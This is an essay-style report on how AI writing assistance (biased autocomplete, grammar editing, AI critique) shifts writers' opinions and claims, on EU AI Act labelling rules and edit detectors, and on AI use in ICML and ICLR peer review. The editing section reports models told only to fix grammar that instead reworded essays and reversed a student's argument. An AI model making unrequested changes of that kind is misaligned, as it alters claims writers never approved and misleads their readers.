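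The mistake is also easy to make because writing feels like expressing one's own thoughts. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, quotes Naaman saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". A writer accepting a suggested end to her own sentence has no particular reason to be on guard, unlike someone reading an advertisement, who knows that somebody wants to change her mind.

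### Three explanations

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why suggested text changes writers' views, and named three possible explanations. Suppose a teacher mildly dislikes standardised tests, but autocomplete suggests that they give poor children a chance to stand out, and the teacher writes that.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. On this account, the teacher is uneasy about having defended something she dislikes, and reduces the conflict by reporting a more favorable opinion of tests.

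Self-perception theory proposes that people who are unsure what they think work it out from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. The teacher need not feel any discomfort; she sees that she has praised tests and concludes that she must quite like them.

In the biased scanning explanation, suggested text changes a writer's view by making some arguments easier to recall. If a teacher writes about testing with suggestions that favour it, the points in favour come to mind first when she later answers a survey on the subject. On this account, her answers depend more on the arguments she considered while writing than on the text she wrote.

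All three accounts predict a shift towards the AI, but they differ over who should shift most and what should prevent it.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should reduce the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | People who freely wrote against a view they held firmly | An excuse, such as an order to argue that side |
| Self-perception | People with no firm view, who learn it from their own text | A reason to think that the text does not reflect them |
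| Biased scanning | People who gave the suggestions the most thought, whatever they wrote | Listing arguments for the other side before the survey |

The people who accepted no suggestions are weaker evidence for biased scanning than they first seem. They had no AI text to justify or learn from, but rejecting a suggestion's wording does not mean ignoring its subject. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written with a biased assistant, showing each a replay of the session and asking what they had been thinking. Suggestions arrived before the writers had worked out their own ideas, and the writers switched from thinking of something to say to judging whether they agreed with the suggestions. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but took up the critical suggestions because they "weren't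 wrong". Another typed fast to stop the suggestions appearing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more often suggestions dealt with a topic, such as mental health, the more that topic featured in the final post, even after accounting for suggested text that the writer had accepted. This may partly be because a model that continues what someone has typed will suggest more on the same subject. But if suggestions do change the topics people choose, a writer can reject every suggestion and still write a slanted essay, and writing it could then change her views through dissonance or self-perception.

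The failed warnings are perhaps better evidence. Telling a writer that the tool is biased gives her an excuse for what she wrote and a reason not to infer her real opinion from it, so on the first two accounts it should have weakened the effect, but it didn't. Biased scanning fits this result better, because knowing that an argument came from a biased source does not remove it from memory. However, most participants did not believe that the tool had affected them, so they may never have used the excuse.

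A cleaner test would show everyone the same live suggestions but stop half of them from writing about the topic. If the views of those who only read the suggestions shifted just as much, their own text could not be the cause. Asking a third group to list opposing arguments just before the survey would test biased scanning directly. The answer affects the remedy, because biased scanning calls for showing writers the missing arguments, while self-perception calls for reminding them which sentences were not theirs.

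### Assistants that nobody has told to take a side

These experiments show what autocomplete can do when someone deliberately biases it, but most people don't use it under those conditions. In the 2023 study, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the assigned side. The participants were online volunteers who worked for small payments and may have cared less about their essays than a lawyer cares about a brief. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, and newer models might persuade more effectively or present both sides more often.

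The evidence on ordinary models suggests a weaker and less predictable slant. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and found that requests for writing help produced the most one-sided replies, mainly because the model argued whichever side the user had asked for. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a leading model answered matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects with different emphasis and tone, a difference that is hard to detect from a single reply. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can be liberal on average and still take a conservative position on a particular topic, so a general warning about bias would not tell the writer which way to correct.

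The largest study of ordinary assistants, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), examines full drafts. In it, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three responses. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose between it and their own.

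The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. More than half of those who did so said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Yet readers who did not know who or what had written the paragraphs judged the writers to be more extreme in the AI versions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. The writers had said they would dislike seeming more extreme.

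In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues used pop-up messages to warn some of them, both before editing and before choosing, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warned writers edited no more often and liked the AI text no less than the others. Williams-Ceci's team had wondered whether warnings might work better if people saw them while writing. These warnings appeared at the moment of decision and still failed, but the follow-up measured what people did with the text, not whether their opinions changed.

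Changing the model's output was more effective. The researchers generated several drafts from each writer's bullet points and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that would come across most like the writer's own paragraph. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%, so companies that compete for users have little reason to make this change.

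A smaller American trial found a change in the opposite direction. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. Roughly half of the 55 used it heavily, and the proportion of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with the result as everyone else. Essays by people who used the model only for information or advice, or hardly at all, resembled those written without AI.

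People chose how heavily to use the model, so those with no strong opinion about money may have handed over more of the work. The two studies may still be consistent. The British writers had given the model an opinion to argue for, and it argued more forcefully than they had. Many heavy users in the American trial may have given the model the question without an opinion to argue for, in which case we would expect a cautious essay.

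In both studies, people who accepted a full draft mostly kept its stance, whether that was a stronger version of their own or a neutral one. Neither study measured what the writers believed afterwards, so we still don't know whether signing a more extreme paragraph makes a person's own views more extreme.

We also don't know how long any shift in opinion lasts. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. In 2023 Waldron reported that the team was studying how long it lasted, but the experiments published in 2026 still measured only short-term effects. A small change that fades by evening would hardly matter to someone writing a single post, but it would matter more to an official who writes assessments all day with the same assistant, because each new document could renew it.

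### Whose text does it feel like?

Disclosure rules generally rely on writers to identify the AI's contribution. When AI writes a whole draft, people do seem to recognise that the text isn't really theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one unaided, edited a GPT-3 text for another, chose from three GPT-3 texts for a third, and took the only GPT-3 text on offer for the fourth. They then posted each card on a website with a blank field for the author.

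In most cases, participants thought the cards with AI text belonged more to the AI than to themselves. But for each kind of AI help, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. Seventeen thought labelling such texts should not be compulsory, and one of them described the AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

In a second experiment, 96 people filled in the author field from a menu that included AI, and 71 selected it. When given a text supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, the same people credited Sasha slightly more often. The two experiments differed in other ways, and a postcard has much lower stakes than a court filing or an essay, but the contrast suggests that many people who leave out the AI are not determined to hide it. Authors will probably be more honest about using AI if a form includes a direct question about it than if they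 have to raise the subject themselves.

Autocomplete is harder to handle with a form. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control of their posts because they could reject or change any suggestion. A writer who receives a finished postcard knows where it came from, but one who has spent five minutes accepting and rejecting phrases, and has written most of the sentences herself, tends to regard the whole text as her own.

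### What a rejected suggestion leaves to disclose

Suppose the funding official writes the reasons for a score with autocomplete running, rejects every suggestion and ends up with a milder opinion of the application than before. Under a rule about AI-drafted language, like those of several American judges, she has nothing to declare because the page contains none. A rule about any use of AI would probably cover her, but it would also cover almost everyone else. England's proposed test for witnesses is whether AI "generated or influenced" the content. That is the right test, but most of the people in these experiments would have sincerely said it did neither.

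As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". This is sensible but may not protect him completely, because the participants in the second experiment recorded their opinions weeks before they saw any suggestions and still shifted. A fuller statement, written the same day and kept in view, might work better. Even if it didn't, the earlier record would let someone else see how far the writer had moved, as the recorded police interview did in the Lewes trial.

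Software could keep part of the record too. The 2023 experiment logged every suggestion shown, including those people refused, and a court or funding body could ask for a similar log where the stakes justified it. For a witness statement, it would be simpler to turn autocomplete off. The witness could then honestly declare that no suggestion had influenced her as she wrote, without having to judge whether one had.

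## Editing: how far polishing changes what a text says

Autocomplete can change a writer's opinion partly because its suggestions arrive while she is still forming that opinion. Editing starts after she has written the text, so it looks much safer, and most rule-makers treat it as safer. For example, Springer Nature does not ask authors to declare AI copy editing, and the English working group's interim report classed spelling and grammar correction as an administrative use.

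There are practical reasons not to make writers declare that a model checked their spelling. More than a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing, according to Abdulhai and colleagues, so the declaration would appear on nearly everything and readers would learn very little from it. Publishers have also long employed copy editors, who correct an author's prose without sharing the credit or the blame.

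Another argument concerns fairness. Suppose a physiotherapist in Lisbon has run a sound trial and writes it up in English, her second language. Reviewers may mark her down for missing articles and odd prepositions, which have nothing to do with the trial. A native English speaker doesn't have this problem, and a colleague with a larger grant can pay a professional editor. A model gives her much the same help for little or no money. A duty to declare that help would fall mainly on people in her position, although AI contributed nothing to the findings.

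These arguments rest on the assumption that editing leaves the substance unchanged. Whether it does depends on the kind of editing the writer asks for and on whether the model does only what she asked.

### One sentence, five edits

The physiotherapist writes, "A daily walk may reduces the risk of falls in older people." A model can correct the grammar by deleting either the "s" or "may", but deleting "may" turns a possible effect into a definite one.

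| Edit | Result | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting, by deleting the "s" | A daily walk may reduce the risk of falls in older people. | It stays a possibility |
| Correcting, by deleting "may" | A daily walk reduces the risk of falls in older people. | It becomes an established effect |
| Rephrasing | Older people who walk daily may be less likely to fall. | It no longer says that walking is the cause |
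| Shortening | Daily walks prevent falls. | It becomes certain, and covers everyone |
| Restructuring | The corrected sentence moves to the top of the summary, and the size of the trial moves to the end. | The words stay the same, but readers meet the claim before its limits |

An edit can also weaken a claim, as the rephrased version does. People who walk every day may fall less because they were healthier to begin with, so saying that walkers fall less is more cautious than saying that walking reduces falls. If the physiotherapist randomly assigned people to walk, her study supports the stronger claim that the edit removed.

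*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), which draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of research articles, explains that qualifiers such as "may", "suggests" or "is associated with" can be part of what a claim means. Editors often cut such words because they look like padding, so polishing can change the claim. Conventions for expressing doubt also differ between disciplines, so a model that edits every field's prose in the same crisp style will sometimes make an author sound surer than her colleagues would expect.

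There are signs that this has happened on a large scale. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive words such as "prove" and "show" barely changed. We would expect this pattern if models were deleting "may" from sentences like the physiotherapist's, since that strengthens the claim without adding an assertive word. But the field may have become bolder between the two periods for other reasons, and *SciZoom* does not extend the finding to other disciplines.

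### What European law exempts

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The requirement does not apply when a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, for instance by making small changes to grammar, readability or format. An edit goes further if it materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent". Spelling and grammar correction and minor stylistic polishing are therefore exempt from marking. Summaries must be marked, and so must rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning"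 beyond minor correction.

The difference between "or" and "and" in those two phrases matters. If a model makes the physiotherapist's paper sound like a newspaper column but keeps every claim, the rewriting is no longer standard editing under the Commission's definition, because the style has changed. Under the Commission's list of examples, though, it may not need a mark, because the meaning has not changed.

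The law firm Covington reported that the draft guidelines treated AI translation as a substantive change that required marking, but the final version exempts it, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The physiotherapist could therefore write the whole paper in Portuguese and let a model choose every English word without marking the result, whereas a thorough paraphrase of her own English would need a mark. The exemption makes sense if meaning is what matters, because translators try to preserve it, but they also have to choose how strongly to state a claim. The Portuguese "pode reduzir" can become "may reduce" or "can reduce", and only "may" leaves open whether walking works at all.

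Article 50(2) is close to an effect-based rule, which is sensible but hard for a provider to apply. Suppose two people ask the same chatbot to fix their grammar, and it deletes an "s" from one text and a "may" from the other. Only the second text needs a mark, but the chatbot has no way of knowing which kind of edit either writer wanted.

Light edits may go unmarked even where a mark is due. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks providers to put an imperceptible watermark in text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that text under 200 tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process, does not need one. A single corrected sentence falls well below that. Light edits to longer texts are also hard to watermark, because text watermarks commonly work by favouring certain words, and a model that changes three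 words on a page has hardly any choices in which to hide a pattern.

### Text that a human has reviewed

Article 50(4) covers deployers, meaning those who use AI systems in their professional work. They must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public about a matter of public interest. They do not have to label it if either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

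The Commission expects people with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, to check the facts. Running a spelling check or approving the text at a glance isn't enough. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the physiotherapist's hospital uses AI to draft a web page on preventing falls, and a doctor checks it and approves the sentence with "may reduce". A press officer then asks a model to make the page punchier, and the model changes "may reduce" to "reduces". According to the Commission, any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exception, so the hospital must label the page or have the doctor review it again. This is one of the better rules on editing because it has a person who understands the claims check them after the last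 substantive AI change.

However, it relies on the press officer noticing that the change was substantive. The code of practice does not require publishers to document the review of each text, so an outsider who doubted the hospital's page could find out who was responsible for it but perhaps not which version the doctor had read.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers had to mark output from new systems from the same date, and had until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market. Faegre Drinker gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The code is voluntary, but on 8 and 9 July the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, judged it adequate for showing compliance, according to Reed Smith. Signing it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied.

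According to Freshfields, the first draft of the code, in December 2025, would have made deployers classify their content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final code drops that classification. It offers optional icons reading "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED", and lets publishers label only the part of a text that AI produced or altered.

Little was lost by dropping the "AI-assisted" category, which would have covered both a corrected comma and a deleted "may". The "modified" icon doesn't distinguish between such changes either, although in tests across several member states people understood icons with a written label better than those without. A task force will look into an interactive version that shows what AI modified. This would be more useful, because a reader of the hospital's page could see that the claim about falls had changed.

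### When the instruction is only to fix the grammar

Most exemptions assume that a model asked for light editing will do light editing. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, about whether self-driving cars are a good idea. An expert had commented on each essay and the student had then revised it, which showed how each writer responded without AI. The researchers gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The instructions ranged from expanding the essay to making only necessary corrections or fixing the grammar without changing the content.

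The researchers converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance, in various directions. The models' edits moved them further and mostly in the same direction, including when the models were instructed to fix grammar or make minimal edits.

The models also changed the mix of words more than the students did. Under the minimal instruction, the models increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%. Cutting pronouns can change what a text claims. For example, shortening "I think the city is not ready" to "The city is not ready" turns an opinion into a statement of fact.

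One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but that America was still not ready. It also removed "perhaps" and added a closing phrase about reaping the cars' advantages. The new sentence is grammatical, but because Haiku reversed the student's reason, it no longer supports the conclusion.

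This is a striking failure, but the experiment may exaggerate how often such failures happen. Models given the grammar instruction also saw the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, and may have made some changes to follow them. The comments cannot explain everything, since the models shifted even further towards emotional language without them. But embeddings change with style as well as with claims, and the finding that models altered students' conclusions comes from a qualitative reading of the essays, which does not give a rate. It would also help to compare the models with a professional copy editor working on the same drafts, since the students were revising their own work and had little reason to restyle it.

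Researchers who build grammar checkers distinguish minimal editing, which repairs only clear errors, from fluency editing, which also makes the text read better. Tests of minimal editing penalise a wrong correction more than a missed error, according to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). By that standard, changing the physiotherapist's "may reduces" to "reduces" is worse than leaving the error in.

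Language models tend to correct too much when they edit. *CLFEC* (2026) tested them on professional writing in Chinese and found that the rate of needless changes was highest in passages that contained no errors. The models often altered style or word choice even when explicitly told not to. *CLFEC* attributes this to models looking for something to change in order to complete the task. If so, a larger share of the changes made to careful writers' work will be unnecessary.

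### Editing that leaves the meaning alone

Prompt wording and training can both reduce over-correction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes earlier research in which changing the wording of the prompt was enough to move GPT models between minimal and fluency editing. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) compared 17 fairly small models, including two versions of a model called Karen that its developers had tuned for correcting grammar. In English, the "strict" version made minimal changes and stayed closest to the original text in both meaning and sentence structure. It scored 0.938 for the correctness of its output, compared with 0.946 for the "creative" version and 0.963 for the best model, so staying close to the author's text lowered accuracy only slightly.

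Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, suggest having one model correct the same text several times and keeping only the edits that enough of the versions share, which needs no extra training. If two of three versions of the physiotherapist's sentence had "may reduce" and one had "reduces", the method would keep her "may". Voting removes edits that the model makes only occasionally, but if the model consistently favoured confident prose, most versions would have "reduces" and she would lose her "may".

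An exemption for editing is fairly safe for a dedicated grammar checker set to make minimal changes and less safe for a general chatbot told to "polish this", although a writer could describe both as help with her English.

The writers who benefit most from the exemption may also find it hardest to check the result. A native speaker who reads "Daily walks prevent falls" will probably notice that it overstates her trial's findings, but someone less sure of her English might think it is the idiomatic way to say what she meant. Native speakers often don't check carefully either. The British writers Röttger's team studied left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited.

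Polishing may also remove features of a person's writing that were never wrong. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States completed writing tasks that drew on their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. The Americans also gained more in efficiency. The tool suggested text rather than correcting it, and India has many fluent English speakers, so the experiment does not measure how editing affects people writing in a second language. But it weakens the assumption that help with English benefits everyone equally.

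The argument from fairness still holds. Requiring the physiotherapist to declare her grammar checker would not restore a "may" that it had removed, and rejecting her paper for misused prepositions would be worse. A better protection would be a tool that lists every change and explains how each one affects her claim, in Portuguese if she prefers.

### Measuring the extent of an edit

Some detectors try to estimate how much of a text AI has edited instead of classifying it as human or AI. EditLens, one of the best known, gives each text a score. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) classifies texts scoring below 0.16 as human, from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited, and above 0.63 as AI-generated. An institution could in principle set such a threshold in its rules and exempt texts that score below it.

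A single score can hide very different kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore separates the scope of the editing, meaning how much of the text AI touched, from its intensity, meaning how heavily AI changed those parts:

**overall magnitude = scope × intensity**

The magnitude of AI editing is the share of a text that was edited multiplied by the intensity of the edits. It is 0.16 whether a model rewrites a fifth of an essay heavily, at an intensity of 0.8, or edits four-fifths of it lightly, at an intensity of 0.2. A teacher would probably treat these two essays quite differently, so *MixDetect* estimates the editing word by word. Its overall figures agree closely with those of EditLens (rank correlations above 0.9). *MixDetect*'s figures rise when AI edits a text further, fall when a human edits AI text, and barely change when one human edits another's work.

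These tools measure how much AI has changed the wording, not how much it has changed the claims. Deleting "may" from the physiotherapist's 250-word summary alters less than 1% of the words, so even a perfect measure of this kind would score the change close to zero. Smoothing every sentence without changing a claim would score far higher. A detector that reads only the finished text would also struggle to catch the deletion, because the deleted word is no longer there and anyone might write "A daily walk reduces the risk."

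Edited text does contain some clues. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found "notably" 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times as often. "Notably" mostly adds little meaning, but "consequently" can add a claim. If the physiotherapist wrote, "The ward started daily walks. Falls declined," and a model joined the two sentences with "consequently," the edit would add the claim that the walks caused the decline, which she had left open.

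Detectors also often miss light polishing. *SnapJudge* (2026) compares several on passages that AI had polished to different degrees. A version of EditLens flagged 65.1% of passages with major polishing, 12.9% of those with minor polishing, and 6.1% of those in which AI had polished one sentence in ten. Of the passages with major polishing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 1.4% and Binoculars flagged 18.2%. Both rely on statistical traces of machine-written text.

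Whether a detector is right to flag a text depends on the rule being enforced. A teacher who bans all AI from an English test and relies on a detector would miss most lightly polished work. A journal that exempts copy editing could mistake a flag for evidence of undeclared drafting and accuse the physiotherapist of hiding something she was allowed to do.

Finding changed claims requires comparing the edited version with the original. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) does this for rewrites by GPT models, tracking how the rewrite treats each assertion and explanation in the original. It also compares qualifications with the material available to the writer, because the data may fully support a confident claim, and a model can add doubts that the data do not justify.

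A word processor could run a simpler check whenever it edits a text. It would list every place where an edit changed a number or added or removed a word such as "may", "not" or "consequently", and ask the writer to confirm each one. The program would have to keep the unedited draft. Teachers could not verify that students' unedited drafts were free of AI, but that matters less here, because the writer herself would use the draft as a record of what she meant to claim.

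## Critique: AI feedback and AI in peer review

Suppose the physiotherapist asks a model to find weaknesses in her trial before she submits the paper. She learns from its reply that she has not reported how many patients in each group had fallen before the trial began. She checks the records, finds that the walking group happened to include fewer people with a history of falls, and changes her firm conclusion to a tentative one. The model's comment changed what the paper claims, even though she wrote every word of the new version.

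AI critique is hard to classify as assistance or authorship because it leaves no AI text in the work to declare or detect. People have also long critiqued each other's work without becoming authors. Colleagues comment on drafts, and peer reviewers, the experts who assess a paper before publication, can demand a new analysis.

An AI critic fits that tradition fairly well when the author asks for the comments, but less well when a reviewer does. If the physiotherapist's reviewer asks a model what is wrong with her paper and adopts its three best points, the model has helped decide his verdict, but she will read those points as an independent expert's.

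Machine-learning conferences have had to deal with AI in peer review sooner than most venues. In computer science, conferences review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and many reviewers were already using language models.

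### A line drawn at judgement

ICML wrote two reviewer policies for 2026. Policy A banned language models at every stage, except when a reviewer encountered one inadvertently in a search engine or spelling checker. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish the finished review. It forbade "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper". Reviewers could not ask a model to assess the paper's quality, find its strengths and weaknesses, propose key points, questions or an outline, or write the review. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything they submitted.

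Compliance with Policy B therefore does not depend on who produced the words. One reviewer might decide that the experiments are too small, make rough notes in her own English, and have a model turn them into fluent paragraphs. She has complied, even if the model wrote most of the words in her review. Another might ask a model what he should ask the authors, choose one of its questions and rephrase it himself. He has broken the rule, although his review contains no AI text. Under an American judge's order about AI-drafted language, both results would probably be reversed.

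ICML also published an example workflow. The reviewer asks a model questions about the mathematics while reading the paper. She then leaves the chatbot and writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, her overall judgement with three main reasons, and her questions for the authors. She returns to the model for polishing only after committing to her own assessment, as in the experiments on advice.

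The boundary is still easy to cross in places. A reviewer may ask whether an assumption in a proof is standard, and if the model replies that it is unusually strong, she has learned of a weakness without asking for one. ICML sensibly forbids asking for a summary, because choosing what to include is already a judgement about what matters. But a model that answers twenty clarifying questions has summarised much of the paper in pieces.

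The organisers based the policies on two anonymous surveys of past reviewers, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. They sent the first to 1,100 people, and 150 replied. Several respondents asked why neither option was a complete ban, so the organisers offered one in a second survey, which 74 of 500 people answered. As reviewers, about 40% of them strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, they split roughly in half over whether to require the ban for their own papers.

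The organisers' hardest decision was whether to let reviewers polish their reviews with a model. About 70% of respondents said they were likely to do so, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. ICML therefore allowed polishing, knowing that this would rule out some ways of detecting breaches.

When the conference opened, support for the ban was lower than the surveys had suggested. Kim and colleagues report that authors required Policy A for 29.4% of papers. Only 16.2% of reviewers preferred it, and half were content with either policy. Only about one in seven people had answered the surveys, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

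### What enforcement could catch

In March, ICML announced that 506 reviewers had used a language model in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, after agreeing to Policy A, which prohibited it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) explains that the organisers had marked the submitted papers in a way that could reveal when a reviewer had given one to a model. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at about 1 in 10,000. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers.

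Those papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers. ICML requires each submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and it rejected the submission if that person had broken the policy. The rule gives reviewers a strong reason to comply, but it also penalizes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review.

The organisers did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. They only had to show that a model had been involved, because any involvement breached Policy A. Under Policy B, the same evidence is almost no evidence of a breach. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to ask about a proof and then had the model polish her notes could trigger the same flag as one who had the model write everything, and the finished review doesn't show what either of them asked the model to do. Kim and colleagues report that the check flagged about 2.9% of reviews under Policy B, on which ICML took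 no action, against 1.5% under Policy A.

AI detectors don't solve this problem either. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human-written reviews that a model had polished as AI-generated, but Policy B explicitly allows such reviews.

Even under Policy A, the check mainly caught careless breaches. After reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that excluded people ICML had already caught. Of 732 reviewers under Policy A, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway. Of 425 under Policy B, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. The most common was brainstorming comments or questions, at 24.2%, while 14.8% had asked for strengths or weaknesses. Another 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not clearly allow or forbid.

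The respondents were more enthusiastic reviewers than average, so the true rates may be higher. Many blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. One admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which Policy B was meant to prevent.

The rules for area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, were less clear. ICML's instructions did not permit them to use generative AI "in any form", but Kim and colleagues report that area chairs received no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used a model. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to synthesise the reviews. A synthesis can matter more than one reviewer's lapse because it determines which complaints look serious.

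Some survey respondents concluded that only a complete ban is defensible, since any permitted use will expand. Others thought unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The second group has the better argument about Policy B's line between permitted and prohibited uses, although a rule that many people follow voluntarily still does some good. The most common reason reviewers gave for not using a model was to comply with policy.

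### Does AI help change the verdict?

Early evidence suggested that AI-assisted reviews gave papers higher scores. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews. Using a detector, they estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews with AI assistance. On a ten-point scale, these reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers.

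They then matched each paper that had one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none and whose other scores were identical. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers the gap was 4.9 points, and those with only human reviews were accepted 73.6% of the time.

The matching controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A reviewer who is short of time, for example, might be more likely both to use AI and to give a generous score. The detector also could not distinguish reviewers who had a model correct their English from those who let it choose the score.

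AI use has grown since then. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a detector-based estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites research finding that such reviews give ratings within a narrow range and fail to separate good papers from bad ones. If so, the harm would come less from generous ratings than from ratings that give little information about a paper's quality.

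*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a different experiment at ICLR 2025, in which AI criticised the reviews. The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked these for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, then privately sent the reviewers suggestions, which they could ignore. The system did not see the reviewers' scores and was not meant to add new criticisms.

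Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated one in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had drawn these cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

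The feedback could still affect what a reviewer thought. One reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption, and the system asked why that was a problem here. The reviewer then wrote a longer comment that cited earlier work and called the assumption "an avenue for future work", which reads more like a suggestion than an objection. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. When the system pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

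Such substantive changes seem to have been uncommon. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers. Those who revised had mostly added explanations or clarified their wording, and one reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. On average, respondents did not feel less accountable for their reviews. The group was small and self-selected, but its answers are consistent with the trial's results, and both are what we would expect of a tool designed not to change reviewers' verdicts.

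Kim and colleagues ran a larger test using ICML's two policies. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth to Policy A. Acceptance rates were 27.0% for the papers they moved and 26.5% for the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Some reviewers of the Policy B papers were working under Policy A, which would have narrowed any gap. So the researchers also assigned willing reviewers to a policy at random and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

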